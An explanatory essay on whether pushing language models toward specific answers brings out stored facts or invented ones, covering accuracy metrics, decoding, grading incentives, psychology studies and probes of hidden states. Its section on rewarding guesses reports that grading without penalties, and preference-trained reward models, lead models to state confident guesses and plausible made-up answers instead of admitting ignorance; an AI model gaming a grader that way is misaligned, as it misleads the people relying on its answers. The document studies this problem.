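# Why pressure toward specific answers might surface knowledge language models already hold

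## What a specific answer is and what it means for a model to know it

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large body of writing. In the process, it stores many facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In closed-book question answering, the model answers from those parameters alone, without a search engine or documents. It often gets such questions wrong, or answers more vaguely than the asker wanted, even when other tests suggest that it has stored the fact. Search mostly removes this problem. With tools switched on, models score almost perfectly on *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions. Without search, one possible remedy is to press the model for exact answers, which might bring out detail it has stored or might just make it invent some.

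### Nested answers

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. Asking where he was born has several true answers: the Kapiolani Medical Center for Women & Children, Honolulu, Hawaii, and the United States. These answers differ in granularity, which is how fine or coarse an answer is. A specific answer is a fine-grained one.

*Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) formally defines specificity. If a relation such as "is located in" holds between Toronto and Ontario, and between Ontario and Canada, and it follows that Toronto is located in Canada, then Ontario is a finer answer than Canada to the question of where Toronto is. Someone with a map can work out the coarser answer from the finer one, but not the finer from the coarser. Dates nest in the same way (a day, a month, a year), and so do categories (a singer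 is a musician).

A fine-grained answer need not be long. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) distinguish granularity from the amount of description. Adding that the skateboarder also set a record gives "The skateboarder won the competition" more information, but the description "the skateboarder" is no more specific than before.

Nesting has a consequence for truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence makes it 97% likely that Obama's birthplace is in the United States, 90% that it is in Hawaii, 80% that it is in Honolulu and 55% that it is that particular hospital. The figures could be different, but their order could not be reversed, because any birth in Honolulu is also a birth in Hawaii:

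P(hospital) ≤ P(Honolulu) ≤ P(Hawaii) ≤ P(United States)

A coarse answer is always at least as likely to be true as any finer answer it contains. How, then, could pushing a model toward finer answers raise its accuracy?

The inequality doesn't rule out gains from pushing a model to be more specific. It applies only when the coarser answer contains the specific one, and "Illinois" is coarser than "Honolulu" but doesn't contain it. If the model would otherwise have said "Illinois" or nothing, a push that produces "Honolulu" yields a correct answer where there would have been none. The inequality also assumes that the evidence is fixed, but a push might change which stored facts the model retrieves. Experiments would have to show whether it does. Whether a push improves accuracy also depends heavily on what "accuracy" means.

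### Three things called accuracy

One meaning is correctness at the finest level, the share of all questions to which the model gives the exact answer. Another is precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct. The last is the correct-answer rate, the share of all questions answered correctly, counting abstentions (answers such as "I don't know") in the total. Some papers call this recall.

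In a made-up example, a model answers ten birthplace questions whose exact answer is a city. A lenient grader counts any true answer as correct when calculating precision and the correct-answer rate. When the model is free to answer as it likes, it names the right city three times, gives a true but vaguer answer four times, answers wrongly once and abstains twice. When it must name a city every time, two of the four vague answers become the right city and two become wrong ones. One of the abstentions becomes a right answer, either guessed or remembered, and the other becomes a wrong answer. In a milder version, the model must name a city or abstain, and it abstains whenever it would have been wrong.

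| Condition | Right city | Vaguer but true | Wrong | Abstained | Correct at finest level | Precision | Correct-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 30% | 88% | 70% |
| Must name a city | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| City or abstain | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Ordering the model to name a city doubles how often it is correct at the finest level, but also raises its false statements from one to four. The milder version raises precision to 100% but lowers the correct-answer rate by 20 points. A paper could truthfully report either change as a gain or a loss in accuracy, depending on how it measures accuracy.

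Real graders also differ in how they score vague answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, count a true answer at any listed level of specificity as accurate. They score informativeness separately, giving full weight to the most specific answer and exponentially less to each coarser one. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, label a right answer at a different level of specificity "partially" correct and leave it out of the score.

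Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, also have a "partially correct" label (for instance "25" where the question asked for one decimal place and the answer was 24.8), but keep those answers in the total. Their main score is an index that subtracts errors:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

On the made-up questions, the model scores 20 on this index with no added instruction. When ordered to name a city, it also scores 20, because three more correct answers cancel three more wrong ones. With the milder instruction, it scores 50. A guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) on average, so guessing is better than not answering only when p is above one half, whereas under plain accuracy any chance of being right is enough.

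These differences change how models rank. In the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and its GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3. On the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 was ahead, 64.3% to 58.2%. The same happens with newer models. On the current leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, with an index of 46.

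### From probabilities to an answer

A language model generates an answer one token at a time rather than looking it up. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it.

A decoding method then chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which gives one fixed answer. It can miss the most probable full answer. For example, if "New" has probability 0.40, split evenly between "New York" and "New Haven", greedy decoding produces one of those two answers, each with probability 0.20, even though "Boston" has probability 0.35. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can get different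 answers on different tries. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on about 1,700 hard closed-book questions. On average, the models answered 21.2% correctly with greedy decoding and 13.3% with a single random sample. For 44.3% of the questions, at least one of 1,000 samples was correct (in effect, pass@1000).

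Some of the gap between 21% and 44% is surely luck rather than stored knowledge. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that knew nothing and picked among the fifty American states at random would name the right one at least once in 100 tries about 87% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that guessing may explain the correct answers their models could produce but not identify.

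A model can store a fact and still rank another answer higher, partly because the probability of a string is the chance that the model produces it, not the chance that it is true. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that different ways of giving a valid answer compete for a fixed amount of probability. GPT-3 could pick "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, yet pick "Canada" when the other option was "U.S. of A.", a rare way of writing the same country.

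Nested answers compete in this way too. Suppose a model gives "Honolulu" 0.22, "Hawaii" 0.18, "the United States" 0.15, the hospital 0.05 and "Chicago" 0.25. The true answers total 0.60, but greedy decoding still produces "Chicago" because it is the most probable single answer. An instruction to name the city might move the probability of the vaguer answers onto "Honolulu", making it the most probable by a wide margin. Asking for detail would then raise accuracy without teaching the model anything, though the same instruction might instead move that probability onto "Chicago".

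Competition among true answers does not explain every case in which the correct answer loses. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that if the probability on all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition cannot have changed which of them wins. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, the vaguer true answer "Volvo" 0.012, and the exact answer "Volvo Buses" practically zero; the exact answer never appeared in 1,000 samples. The gap between "BMW" and "Volvo" is 0.749, and all the remaining strings together hold only 0.227, so the wrong association with BMW would have won even if the probabilities of every variant of "Volvo" had been combined.

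Models seem to differ in how often they favor a vague true answer over a specific one. In older models such as BERT and GPT-2, Huang and colleagues found that the more specific of two true answers was more probable in only about 60% of cases. By contrast, Yona and colleagues found that Google's PaLM 2, under standard decoding, tended to give specific answers that were often false. With greedy decoding, the larger version matched the most specific answer on 49.5% of questions and a less specific true answer on only another 5.6%. On the other 44.9%, it matched no true answer at any level of detail. Because such a model gives few answers that are true but vague, most of any gain from pushing it for detail would have to come from questions it was getting wrong.

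### Four ways to press for detail

Specificity pressure is any instruction, training example or reward that pushes a model toward more specific answers. Its forms differ mainly in whether anything checks that the added detail is correct.

The easiest way to apply pressure is with a prompt that asks for detail or forbids abstention. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and the pressure is the same whether or not the answer is true. A prompt can also include examples. Huang and colleagues made GPT-2 favour more specific answers by putting a few specific answers before the question. Prompts can also discourage specific answers, like the one Jackson and colleagues use, which tells the model to answer only if it is confident.

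Fine-tuning on detailed answers changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on questions paired with exact answers. These answers are normally true, but developers may not have checked whether the model had already stored them. The training may teach the model to state facts it had stored, but if it hadn't stored them, it may learn only to answer a birthplace question, for example, with the name of a hospital.

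When a model is trained with a reward, it produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may reward detail alone. Ellinger and colleagues' score shows how one could build such a reward, since it measures how specific a text is, regardless of whether it is true. Lower scores mean more specific text, so "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" gets 29 and the same sentence with "the United States" gets 55. Ellinger and colleagues propose using the score as a training signal to match detail to confidence, so that the model gives coarser answers when it is unsure. But a reward based only on low scores would favor a false city as much as the true one.

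A truth-checked reward, which the grader gives only for correct answers, does not by itself push a model to be specific. With the invented probabilities for Obama's birthplace, a grader who accepts any true answer would reward "the United States" 97% of the time and "Honolulu" 80%, so training would favour the country. To push the model toward the city, the grader has to reject less specific answers or reward them less. If the grader accepts only "Honolulu" or something more specific, the model does better by answering "Honolulu", which is correct 80% of the time, than by naming the hospital, at 55%, and it gains nothing from inventing a ward.

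### What "know" can mean

Whether pressure brings out a model's knowledge or produces made-up details also depends on what it means for the model to know something. Researchers use at least four working definitions of knowing.

In the most demanding sense of knowing, the model states the fact on request. Calderon and colleagues ask four questions about each fact, two phrased in the direction of the source text and two in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. They sample eight responses to each question and count the model as knowing the fact only if more than half of the gradable responses are right on all four.

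A weaker sense of knowing requires only that the model state the fact in some context. Calderon and colleagues give the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact and have it either finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If it succeeds at either task, they call the fact encoded, meaning that the model has stored it, whether or not it can produce it when asked without that text. They use "recall" to mean retrieving an encoded fact to answer a question.

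Or the model may recognise the fact, for example by choosing it from four options. Gekhman and colleagues generalise this by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and counting how often the correct one scores higher. For the Volvo question, they show two correct answers and four wrong ones, or eight pairs. If each answer's score is the model's probability of producing it, the correct answer scores higher in three of the eight pairs.

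In the last sense, a model can know a fact without producing any output. It knows the fact if a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, can recover the fact from those states.

None of these tests rules out a good guess, and vague answers are easier to guess. Yona and colleagues note that "Russia" will often be the right answer for a person with a Russian-sounding name, while guessing the right city from the name is much less likely. A correct exact answer is therefore better evidence of a stored fact than a correct vague one, provided the model has not had hundreds of tries.

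## Three views of what pressure for specific answers does

Researchers disagree about what happens when someone pushes a vague or mistaken model toward exact answers. On the surfacing view, the push brings out detail the model has stored but would have left unsaid. On the fabrication view, the push makes the model guess, and exact guesses are usually wrong. On the matching view, each answer should be as detailed as the model's confidence allows, which may mean making it more or less specific.

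### Bringing out stored detail

*Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) opens with an invented interview in which a witness says an event happened at around 5 o'clock, maybe 5:30. When the interviewer asks for something more specific, the witness thinks for a moment and says it was between 5:15 and 5:30. The witness had more detail than the first answer gave, but reported it only after a further question.

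Cohen and colleagues think something similar happens with language models because of how often words occur together in training text. "Barack Obama" probably occurs near "the United States" much more often than near the name of the hospital where he was born. The country can therefore be the most likely completion of "Barack Obama was born in", even for a model that has stored the hospital's name. But how often writers mention the country depends on what their readers need, and someone who wrote "the United States" may well have known the city. If so, the model's vague answer reflects how people write and reveals little about what the model has stored.

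A passing remark about Obama's birthplace usually needs to name only the country. A question that asks for the hospital reads more like a quiz, and quiz text is more likely to include the hospital's name. On this account, pressure for a specific answer teaches the model nothing new, but it gets the asker a more specific answer that is no less accurate.

Cohen and colleagues assume this explanation without testing it. It also covers only answers that are true but vague, which PaLM 2 rarely gave in Yona and colleagues' experiment. To explain wrong answers, the surfacing view must instead assume that the model has encoded the fact but the question fails to retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues designed their tests to find such facts. In such cases, a demand for detail could help by adding a cue. "Which hospital?" narrows the search to hospitals, whereas "be more specific" does not. If failed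 retrieval is the problem, the two prompts should therefore have different effects.

Training with a reward could do more than a prompt. If a model names the right hospital in one sample out of fifty, rewarding that sample makes the model more likely to name that hospital again. Cohen and colleagues report that training toward more specific correct answers made their models more informative and more precise, though it also taught them to abstain.

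### Rewarding guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday. The prompt requested a day and month, and only if the model knew them. In three tries, the model gave three different wrong dates. The right date is in autumn, but a model that knew only that much could not say so in the required format.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, the initial training on text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so the model must have read each one. To prove that this leads to errors, they use the model to sort statements into true and false, counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model generates false statements is at least roughly twice the error rate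 of this sorting. If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the sorting will often be wrong, so the model will often generate false birthdays.

For facts without a pattern, the size of the problem depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. Let s be the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question, N the number of examples, and W the number of wrong answers to each question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

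error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and is usually small after pretraining. With s at 20%, a hundred million examples and 364 wrong dates for every birthday, the model answers at least about 18% of the questions falsely if δ is zero. If each question asked only for the season, it would have three wrong answers, 2/W would be 67%, and the formula would not guarantee any errors. The formula gives a useful minimum error rate only when each question has many possible wrong answers, as with exact dates, names and titles.

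Earlier research also found that models fabricate more about a concept the less often it appears in their training data. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, found that models treat these concepts much as they treat rare ones. The hospital in Cohen and colleagues' example is a rare detail, and they use its rarity to explain why a model leaves it out. Someone who holds the fabrication view would take the same rarity as a reason to doubt that the model has stored it.

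A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, because of how they are graded. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so its expected score is never lower than that of an abstention, however small p is.

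Suppose two models know the same things, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The guesser will get the higher score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The guesses also tend to be exact, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn", which would get no credit from a grader who wants the date.

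Rewards based on human preferences may make this worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which developers train to predict the answers people prefer and then use to train language models. Because people often prefer confident, fluent answers, a plausible made-up answer can score higher than an admission of ignorance.

The argument about incentives explains why models guess, but it doesn't show that their guesses are uninformed. A model that gets 30% of exact birthdays right must have stored something, because chance is only 1 in 365. A test that doesn't penalize wrong answers would elicit that 30%, along with false answers to the other 70%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the false answers do.

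### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose making that cost explicit. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then scores, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model gets the best expected score by answering only when its confidence passes the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, the same as in the AA-Omniscience index, 0.75/0.25 = 3 for t = 0.75, and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for t = 0.9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly prints 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

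The invented probabilities for Obama's birthplace show how the penalty affects detail. The table gives each answer's average score if the grader accepts any true answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Hospital (55% likely) | Honolulu (80%) | Hawaii (90%) | United States (97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
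| 0.9 | 9 | −3.50 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

As the threshold rises, naming the hospital starts to score worse than saying nothing, and then naming Honolulu does too. But "the United States" has the best score in every row, so the penalty does not by itself push a model toward detail. The same is true of any reward that treats all true answers alike.

Kalai and colleagues do want models to be informative. They say a model should give the most useful response in which it has at least t confidence. In the table, that would be the hospital when t is 0.5, Honolulu when t is 0.75 and Hawaii when t is 0.9.

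They also want the threshold stated in the question. Otherwise, no imperfect model can score best under both light and heavy penalties, because a light penalty favors a bolder model and a heavy one favors a more cautious model. With a stated threshold, the same model can adjust its answers to each penalty.

### Matching detail to confidence

Psychologists studied this way of choosing an answer in people long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) ran three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. The rankings fitted a model in which people trade accuracy against informativeness. In their example, a forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80% is likely to be correct but is too vague to be useful.

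Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, studied the simpler choice between answering and staying silent. They measured precision, which they call accuracy, and the correct-answer rate, which they call quantity.

In three earlier experiments by the same researchers, people who produced their own answers were 61% to 89% more accurate when they could skip questions than when they had to answer every one. When a single mistake would lose them all their winnings, a quarter of the participants made no mistakes, but the group as a whole also gave fewer correct answers.

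Pressure to report more had much less effect. Koriat and Goldsmith review studies in which experimenters paid people to give as many correct answers as possible, or forced them to give more answers, and the number of correct answers generally didn't rise. When experimenters told people to be less inhibited, most of the extra answers were wrong. This counts against the surfacing view if models resemble people here, but they may not. People in these experiments are usually told to remember as much as possible, so they are already trying, whereas nothing in a model's training on ordinary text pushes it toward the most specific answer it has stored.

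Goldsmith and colleagues extended the research from whether people withhold an answer to how much detail they give. Forty students answered 40 questions about dates and quantities, each at two levels of detail. For example, they said when the Berlin Wall fell to within two years and to within ten. They then chose which of the two answers they would give as an expert witness before a government committee. The students could tell, imperfectly, which of their narrow answers to trust. They chose the narrow answer 41% of the time, and it was right in 50% of those cases. When they chose the wide answer, their narrow one was right only 21% of the time.

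A later experiment in the same paper added money. Students earned 1 shekel for a correct wide answer and lost 1 for any wrong answer. A correct narrow answer earned 2 shekels on half the questions and 5 on the other half. The larger reward raised the share of narrow answers from 19% to 29%, but their accuracy fell from 65% to 45%. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that, for every 100 questions, correct narrow answers rose from about 12 to 13 and wrong ones from about 7 to 16.

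The experimenters paid only for correct answers, yet nearly all the additional detail was false. But the students had written both answers before they saw the payoffs and couldn't change what they had written. The reward could make them more willing to commit to a detail but couldn't help them remember one, so the experiment doesn't test the surfacing view.

The students seemed to give the narrow answer whenever their confidence in it passed a threshold. That rule predicted about 90% of their choices, and the larger reward lowered the threshold from 74% to 58%. How well the rule works depends on how accurate their confidence is. In another experiment, students were on average 45% confident in their narrow answers, but only 28% of those answers were right. Someone that overconfident will give answers that are too specific even when trying to match detail to confidence.

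People's answers depend on more than their confidence. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave a more specific answer than their confidence supported, apparently because an answer they could be sure of would have been too vague to be useful. When "don't know" was an option, they could avoid giving either kind of answer.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) introduces a method for making language models less specific when they are unsure. Suppose a model is asked for the largest US city and answers Los Angeles most often but sometimes New York or Chicago. The method samples many answers, groups those that mean the same thing and starts with the most common. It then adds other answers to the set, closest in meaning first. For each set, a language model writes a claim that is true of every answer in it and false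 of those outside. If the set contains Los Angeles and New York but not Chicago, the claim might be that the largest city is on the coast. "I don't know" corresponds to the set of all possible answers.

Jiang and colleagues use questions with known answers to decide how far to widen the set. They set a limit on the error rate and pick a setting that stays below it, with a statistical guarantee for new questions from the same source. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters made fewer factual errors than OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The grading didn't penalise vagueness, so the smaller model was more truthful without knowing more. The method also never gives more detail than the model's most common answer. It can replace a doubtful city with a coast, but if the model's usual answer is "the United States", it will not find Honolulu.

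### Where the views part

Pressure for a specific answer can surface a detail only if the model has stored it. Otherwise, the model can only guess. How often the detail appears in training text isn't enough to tell whether it was stored, because a model may store a rare detail and still seldom state it. Better evidence would be finding a correct, hard-to-guess detail in the model's internal states or in its answers to a different question.

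A model might also have stored a fact without being able to tell it from a guess. The matching view and the penalty for errors both depend on the model telling the two apart, because otherwise it will either state both or withhold both. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI results showing that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and less well afterward. But those questions had only four options, and judging a birthday the model has just produced may be harder.

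The surfacing view also depends on a reward being able to bring out the detail. Paying people did little to improve their recall, but training with a reward changes a model's parameters, while payment can't change what a student has already learned. But the reward can strengthen only answers the model sometimes produces. Any gain would also have to appear on questions not used in training, because the model could have learned the answers to the training questions from the grader.

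Finally, the views differ on whether the reward has to check that the answer is true. If vague answers are a habit and the detail behind them is mostly right, rewarding detail alone might be enough. If the model often lacks the detail, the same reward would encourage it to make details up. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that even checking may not be enough, because accurate grading still encourages guessing unless a wrong answer scores lower than no answer.

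## Facts that probes find inside a model but its answers miss

As a language model reads a question, each layer turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the last of these lists. The hidden states could therefore contain traces of a fact that is missing from the answer, and researchers use probes to look for them.

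### How to build a correctness probe

A correctness probe uses a model's hidden state to estimate whether the answer the model has just processed is right. Gekhman and colleagues started with questions about four relations: a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer and a musician's record label. For training, they kept 500 questions per relation that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and used those answers as the right ones. To get a wrong answer to each question, they drew 200 samples at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, and picked one of the errors.

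They labelled an answer right if it exactly matched the reference answer. For the test questions and the wrong training answers, another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged the answers that didn't match. They checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that more than 99% of all labels were accurate. That figure overstates how reliable the "right" labels were, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1. About 9% of the manufacturer answers labelled right were wrong.

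The researchers then ran each question and answer through the model, as though the model had generated the answer, and recorded the hidden states. *LUMOS* (2026), which uses a similar method, takes the hidden state at the last token, after the model has processed the question and the whole answer.

The classifier itself is simple. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

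score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that right answers score close to 1 and wrong answers close to 0. Gekhman and colleagues trained one probe for each layer, kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions, and then tested it on new questions.

Gekhman and colleagues trained only on questions the model could answer because a probe trained on whatever answers a model generates could learn the wrong thing. Most of the right answers would come from familiar questions and most of the wrong ones from unfamiliar questions, so the probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar questions without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They describe this risk but did not measure it.

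The same problem can arise in testing. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A probe can do well just by recognising hard questions if the two answers come from different questions, but not if they answer the same one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives an example from models that run their hidden states through the same layers several times. Early in the models' reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions that already accounted for difficulty, but they could still separate two answers to the same question.

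### Early probes

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a model asked whether Sting is a police officer. The model put 70% on "yes" and 20% on "no", perhaps because Sting sang in a band called the Police. A probe gave "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct. Some researchers had taken such disagreements to mean that models say things they know to be false.

Liu and colleagues tested that interpretation on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using three sets of questions with two possible answers each. The probes were more accurate than the models' outputs every time. For GPT-J, the gap was under 1 point on yes-or-no questions drawn from web searches, 4.5 points on science questions, and more than 20 points on a set of true and false statements called CREAK.

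But most of the disagreements came when either the probe or the output was unsure. Suppose a model's output is 90% confident in "yes" and the probe leans 55% toward "no". If "no" is correct, the probe is right, but this is weak evidence that the model had stored the answer. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration: their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

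The outputs also contained some information that the probes missed. In four of the six combinations of model and question set, a weighted average of output and probe was more accurate than the probe alone.

The probes had also learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe of the original model by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the search questions. This partly supports the surfacing view, since it suggests that training can bring a model's outputs up to the level of a probe of its hidden states. It also makes a probe's lead over the outputs of a model without such fine-tuning hard to interpret.

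In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the evidence of whether a longer reply is correct is concentrated in the tokens that give the exact answer. If a model writes "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, on the island of Oahu", a probe for the birthplace does better reading the hidden states at "Honolulu" than at the end of the sentence. Probes trained on one kind of task often did poorly on others, which is evidence against a single truth signal that works across all tasks.

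Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. The probe sometimes picked the right answer to questions the model usually got wrong. This comes closer to showing that the model has stored the fact than error detection does, because a model's internal state can reflect uncertainty about "Chicago" even if the model hasn't stored "Honolulu".

### Ranking the right answer first

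Gekhman and colleagues built this kind of comparison into their definition of knowledge, which pairs each right answer with each plausible wrong one. For any method of scoring answers:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

If K is 1, the model has full knowledge of the fact by that score. It has hidden knowledge if an internal score, computed from its hidden states, gives a higher average K than any external score, computed from its output probabilities.

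They used three external scores. The first is the probability that the model produces the answer. The second adjusts that probability for length, so that long answers don't score lower merely because they have more tokens. For the third, they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of the reply "correct". The internal score comes from the probe.

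The bus question from earlier, about which company makes the Volvo B58, shows how the four compare on Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Adjusted for length | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
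| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

When asked to judge answers, the model rates "Volvo Buses" as highly as "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count as a win. Only the probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones, but its highest score is 0.465, so a cutoff of one half would reject all six. K measures whether the scores are in the right order, so a model can have full knowledge by this definition even if its probe scores every answer below one half.

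The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of three models and four relations. The average relative gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, or about 40% overall. A 40% gap would mean, for example, ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%. Qwen3-32B is about four times as large as Llama but has nearly the same gap, so size alone doesn't seem to explain why the models differ. All four are small compared with today's leading models, which may have different gaps.

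### Right answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the sampled answers and scored them all. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though none of the samples contained it. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

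Luck can't explain much of the probe's success. When asked about spouses, the models gave more than 200 different answers per question on average. Ranking 200 wrong answers and one right one at random would put the right one first about 0.5% of the time. The probe put it first for roughly one in six of the questions where none of the model's sampled answers was correct.

The prompt already pressed Llama and Mistral for an exact answer. It told them to reply with only the correct entity and to try their best to find it, although they could say "None". For these questions, the models still did not give the correct answer in a thousand tries. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that post-training may be partly to blame, by concentrating probability on one answer or favouring fluent replies over factual ones, but they did not test either idea.

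Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Part of that gain was possible without a probe, since choosing the most common answer gave 22.0% and choosing the most probable sampled answer gave 22.3%. The comparison leaves out the model's own judgement of whether an answer is correct, which had the highest K of the external scores, so it doesn't show how much the probe adds to the best method that uses only outputs.

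A larger gap between internal and external knowledge also didn't mean a larger gain in accuracy. Gemma had the largest gap, but the probe raised its accuracy by only 1 point, while Llama had the smallest and gained 3.3 points. This can happen because K measures how well a scorer ranks all the right answers above the wrong ones, while choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first. Suppose a question has two right answers and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A scorer that ranks one right answer first and the other last orders three of the pairs correctly and chooses a right answer. A scorer that ranks a wrong answer first and the two right ones next orders four pairs correctly but chooses a wrong answer.

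When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the samples, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. That gain isn't achievable in practice, because someone has to supply the right answer first.

### Whether the probe adds the knowledge it finds

The facts a probe finds probably come from the model rather than from the labelled answers used to train the probe. Learning whom one novelist married doesn't help with another novelist's marriage, and Gekhman and colleagues kept subjects and answers that appeared in the training questions out of the test.

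They also trained classifiers on the words of the question and answer alone, and others on the numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed it. These classifiers sorted the training answers almost perfectly, but on new questions they were right 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. A probe trained on Qwen3-32B's hidden states was right 64% of the time. The 14-point difference has to come from something the model's layers added.

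The comparison with the external scores is less even, because the probe was trained on 2,000 questions to predict correctness from hidden states and the external scores had no such training. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that fine-tuning the model might have closed some of the gap. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. They describe their measure of internal knowledge as a lower bound, because a better probe might find more. But a better prompt might also reveal more external knowledge, so the gap could be larger or smaller than 40%.

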